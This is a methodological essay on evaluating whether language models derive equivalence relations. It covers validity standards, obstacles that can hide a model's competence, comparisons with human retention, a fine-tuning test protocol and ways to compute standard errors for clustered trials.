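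*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes better evidence using two standards from psychological testing. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, and discriminant validity means that they correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. If equivalence tests measure how models generalize relations, scores on them should correlate more strongly with scores on reversal questions, or on questions about the consequences of edits, than with scores on history trivia.

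Comparing many models can be misleading because strong models tend to do well on everything. *Gold vs. Translation* warns that any two benchmarks will correlate unless researchers control for the models' general ability.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing copies of one model, each trained on a different set of syllables. Each copy also learns a response to one stimulus, such as answering in capital letters when D1 appears, and the experimenter checks whether A1 produces the same response. Suppose 12 of 20 sets form classes, and the response transfers in ten of those 12 but in only two of the other eight. If class formation and transfer were unrelated, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur in about one in 65 experiments. Differences in general strength couldn't explain the result, because all the copies started out the same.

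### From a failure to "the model cannot"

The argument from a failure also has four premises:

- The model learned the baseline relations.
- Nothing else about the test prevented it from answering correctly.
- It fails in other formats too.
- The failure isn't limited to one model, one way of training it or one task.

*Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability* generalized from the failure of six models to language models as a whole, but newer models have since passed a similar test. In a related argument about the reversal curse, *Putting reasons back into reasoning* cites GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise when given his mother's name, and argues that a model that had mastered such reasoning wouldn't fail this way. But models easily reverse the same kind of sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem may be recalling the fact rather than reasoning about it.

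Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a student who cheats can do well without competence, and an anxious student can do badly despite having it. They object that researchers who study language models usually apply the distinction only to successes, and they describe several obstacles that can hide a model's competence.

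A model may fail a test because the task requires an unrelated skill. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences instead of asking it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a test of whether models understand false beliefs. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right completion.

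Spelling can also be an obstacle because a model reads tokens, not letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares a model's trouble with the letters in "strawberry" to a perceptual limit, which is weak evidence about its ability to think. A model's failure on nonsense syllables could be weak evidence for the same reason if it reads each syllable as several tokens.

A model may also have too little computation available before it has to answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run some of its layers repeatedly. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights, the model preferred "jars" after a few passes through those layers and "glow sticks" after more passes.

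Finally, one process in a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformers learned a general method for adding, but memorized answers continued to interfere with their results on new problems until later in training. A model given an equivalence test at a similar stage would fail even though it had already learned the general method.

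Anyone can attribute a failure to some hidden obstacle, so such an explanation should count only if removing the obstacle lets the model pass. One study found that people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

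The distinction may not matter to a developer, because a failure under the conditions users will meet is a real problem even if the model could succeed under others.

### The same answers by another route

A person and a model can give the same answers for different reasons. Raemaekers and colleagues warn against assuming that their models solve problems as people do. Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake, dismissing a model's success because its method isn't human. They compare a model that looks up memorized sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition. The first isn't competent, because it will fail on sums it hasn't seen, but the second is, even though people don't add that way.

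On this view, a difference in mechanism matters when it limits how far the success extends, which seems right for equivalence tests. The direct A-to-C links in the identity-bridge experiments would be a good way to pass if they stayed reliable as the number of relations grew.

Examining a model's internal activity can show which kind of method it uses. Qin and colleagues recorded this activity while models read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and the same sentences about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at the first "Eve". If the models had stored Eve as "Daisy's daughter", they should have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. Instead, the models put Eve in Beth's place in the family, answering that her mother was Alice and treating Carol as her daughter.

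The models therefore stored a person's place in the family separately from the person's name. Qin and colleagues also found that the two parts add together, so a change in activity that moves one name to a new place in the family also works for other names. This is good evidence of a general method and fits the finding that random names didn't reduce accuracy. But the evidence concerns relations stated in the prompt, not relations learned in training.

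Other internal measures are harder to interpret. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) used 3,600 pairs of concepts with three types of relation, such as part and whole. A simple classifier identified the type from BERT's internal representation of each pair 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But the representations of pairs with the same relation didn't group together until Gawin fine-tuned BERT on the task, which also raised accuracy to 90 percent. Gawin concludes that performance doesn't necessarily imply structured understanding.

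That general conclusion is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The classifier had learned from labeled pairs, so the 79 percent partly reflects that training and not just BERT. The grouping measure could also miss a structure like the one Qin and colleagues found. Two pairs could share a component for "part and whole" and still be far apart because they contain different words.

### How often people pass

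People don't always form equivalence classes or keep them, though researchers often compare models with an ideal person who does both. In *Assessing the Long-Term Maintenance of Two, 3-Member Equivalence Classes*, Silveira, Regaço and colleagues (2026) taught 25 adults to match happy and angry faces (A) to abstract shapes (B and C), then tested whether they could match B to C and C to B. To pass, a participant had to get at least 11 of 12 trials right in each direction. Immediately after training, 22 of the 25 passed. Of the 23 who took the test again thirty days later, only eight passed.

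At least 12 of the 15 who failed the later test had passed the earlier one, so their failure doesn't show that they were unable to derive relations. We can't tell what they had lost, because Silveira and colleagues didn't retest the trained pairings. The participants may have forgotten which shape went with which face, which would have left them no basis for deriving the untrained relations.

Even eight may be too high a count. With only two classes, a person who remembers nothing might still pair each B with a different C and answer the reverse trials consistently. That person would get every trial right or every trial wrong, and so would pass half the time. Silveira and colleagues recommend a third class or a third comparison for a different reason. People can get one of two classes right just by rejecting the other.

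Retention varies widely between studies. Silveira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with classes of four, in which 69 percent of participants retained the class with happy faces for 30 days, compared with 50 percent for the class with neutral faces and 38 percent for the one with angry faces. In another experiment, all 24 adults responded correctly after two and four weeks, but they had repeated the training each time. The day of the week can also matter. In *A "Happy Hour" Effect in Translational Stimulus Relations Research*, Critchfield and Fienup (2026) report that college students did markedly worse on Fridays, especially on untaught relations.

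There is therefore no single human score to compare a model with. A fair comparison requires people with the same training, criterion and delay. Delay has no exact counterpart in models, because a model's weights change only during training. The closest equivalent to a month of ordinary life is probably more training on unrelated text.

Variation among people also affects how strict a test should be. Carrillo and colleagues reasoned that if a network forms equivalence classes, it should pass under every training condition. Many people wouldn't meet that standard, because adults form classes less reliably after some training structures than others.

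### A worked protocol

The following design is for a language model that the experimenter can fine-tune. Each stimulus set has 16 nonsense syllables in four classes of four. The A syllables all start with one letter, the B syllables with another, and so on. The experimenter uses only syllables that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens, and assigns them to classes at random within these limits.

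Training follows a linear series (A to B, B to C, C to D), which gives three baseline relations per class and 12 per set. Each training text contains a single trial. Some trials present one sample and four comparisons. The three wrong comparisons have the same letter label as the correct one but come from the other classes, so A1 appears with B1, B2, B3 and B4. Showing each relation with all 24 orders of the comparisons gives 288 trials. Other trials have no options and ask, for example, "Which syllable starting with C goes with ZID?" Only the model's answer counts toward the training loss, and the software must not join trials.

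Transitivity can be tested without answer options by giving the first letter of the answer. "Which syllable starting with V goes with ZID?" rules out the trained answer, CUG, and points to VEK without naming it. The baseline questions have the same wording, so a model that can't handle first letters will fail those too.

The mastery criterion is a correct answer on all 12 baseline relations, with the right comparison in each of the four positions and again without options. If the model can't reach it, the experimenter reports a training failure and not a failure to derive. The tests are as follows:

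| Test | Pairings in each class | Pairings in a set | Trials with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | AA, BB, CC, DD | 16 | 64 |
| Symmetry | BA, CB, DC | 12 | 48 |
| Transitivity | AC, BD, AD | 12 | 48 |
| Symmetry and transitivity together | CA, DB, DA | 12 | 48 |

The multiple-choice version has four questions for each pairing, with the right option in a different position each time. The recall version has one question for each of the 36 non-reflexive pairings. A yes-or-no version has two questions for each of the 52 pairings, one with the right partner and one with a wrong one. The model gets no feedback, and every question starts a new conversation. The experimenter runs every version once with written reasoning and once without.

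The next table shows the average score, in percent, that each of four simple rules would get. The first number in each cell is for a careless design, in which the wrong comparisons in training can be any stimulus from another class, every yes-or-no statement is true, the right option always comes first, and members of a class have similar names. The second number is for the design above. The "always yes" rule applies to the yes-or-no version, and the other three apply to trials with options.

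| Test | Exclusion | Always yes | First option | Most similar word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 81 → 25 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 100 |
| Symmetry | 75 → 25 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 25 |
| Transitivity | 100 → 25 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 25 |
| Symmetry and transitivity together | 50 → 25 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 25 |

In the careless design, exclusion leaves the choice to chance only when the sample is a D syllable, as the lookup table did with F stimuli. Its expected symmetry score is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.25) / 3, or 75 percent.

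A model that always chooses the most similar word will pass the reflexivity test, so its reflexivity score shouldn't count toward a pass. The experimenter should report that score separately, next to the model's score for matching syllables it never trained on.

None of these rules directly produces an answer in the recall version. But a model that has learned only which four syllables start with V would still name the right one about a quarter of the time.

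Four controls help to explain the scores:

- The model takes every test before fine-tuning. Apart from reflexivity, it should score about 25 percent with options, 50 percent on yes-or-no questions and close to zero in recall. Higher scores would mean that the syllables or the questions give away answers.
- A lookup table learns from the same trials with options. It should get every baseline trial right and score about 25 percent on the tests.
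- Another copy of the model trains on shuffled classes. The experimenter deals out the B-to-C pairings again so that none stays the same, then scores the answers with the original key. Every transitivity test depends on a B-to-C link, so a model that derives its answers should score zero. A model that relies on similar names would score as well as before.
- The model before fine-tuning gets the 12 baseline relations in its prompt, in random order, and answers the same questions. If it fails here too, its difficulty isn't specific to relations learned in training. It may not take "goes with" to be a relation that it can reverse or chain.

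### Counting sets, not trials

Twenty stimulus sets, each with new syllables and a new copy of the model, provide 960 symmetry trials with answer options. The 960 answers are not independent, because those within a set depend on one training run and one random assignment of syllables. If a model matches B1 to A3, it will probably do so wherever A3 appears among the options, so four trials amount to one answer. Answers to different samples can also depend on each other. For example, a model that matches each B to a different A can't get exactly three out of four right.

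Suppose a model gets 18 of the 48 symmetry trials right in one set, where guessing would give 12 on average. If it guessed afresh on each trial, it would score 18 or more about 4 percent of the time, so many researchers would call the score statistically significant. But a score that high would occur about 16 percent of the time if the model guessed once for each pairing and then repeated that answer.

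A reasonable threshold for passing a set is 44 of 48 trials, or 92 percent, on each of the three tests that count. The chance of passing by luck depends on how closely the answers are linked, which the experimenter doesn't know. A pessimistic assumption is that the model randomly picks one of the 24 ways to match four items one-to-one with four others, then bases all its answers on that match. It would then pass one set in 24 by luck, but the chance of passing four or more of 20 sets would still be less than 1 percent.

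Four passes out of 20 would therefore rule out luck, but they would hardly show that the model generalizes reliably. To show reliability, the experimenter needs to report the proportion of sets that passed and its margin of error. If 16 of 20 sets passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 58 to 92 percent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of an average score when questions come in groups:

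SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

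The difference could be much larger in an equivalence test. Suppose a test has 20 sets of 144 scored trials, and a model gets every trial right in 12 sets and every trial wrong in the other eight. Its score over all 2,880 trials is 60 percent. The ordinary standard error is 0.9 percentage points, but the standard error grouped by set is 11 points.

Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't solve this. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that repeated answers to one question also form a group. In one of Miller's examples, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Reducing the rest requires new questions, which in an equivalence experiment means new stimulus sets.

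To compare two models, the experimenter should train both on the same 20 sets and compare them set by set, because a set that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. People can take the same tests with one set each, so each person counts as one observation.
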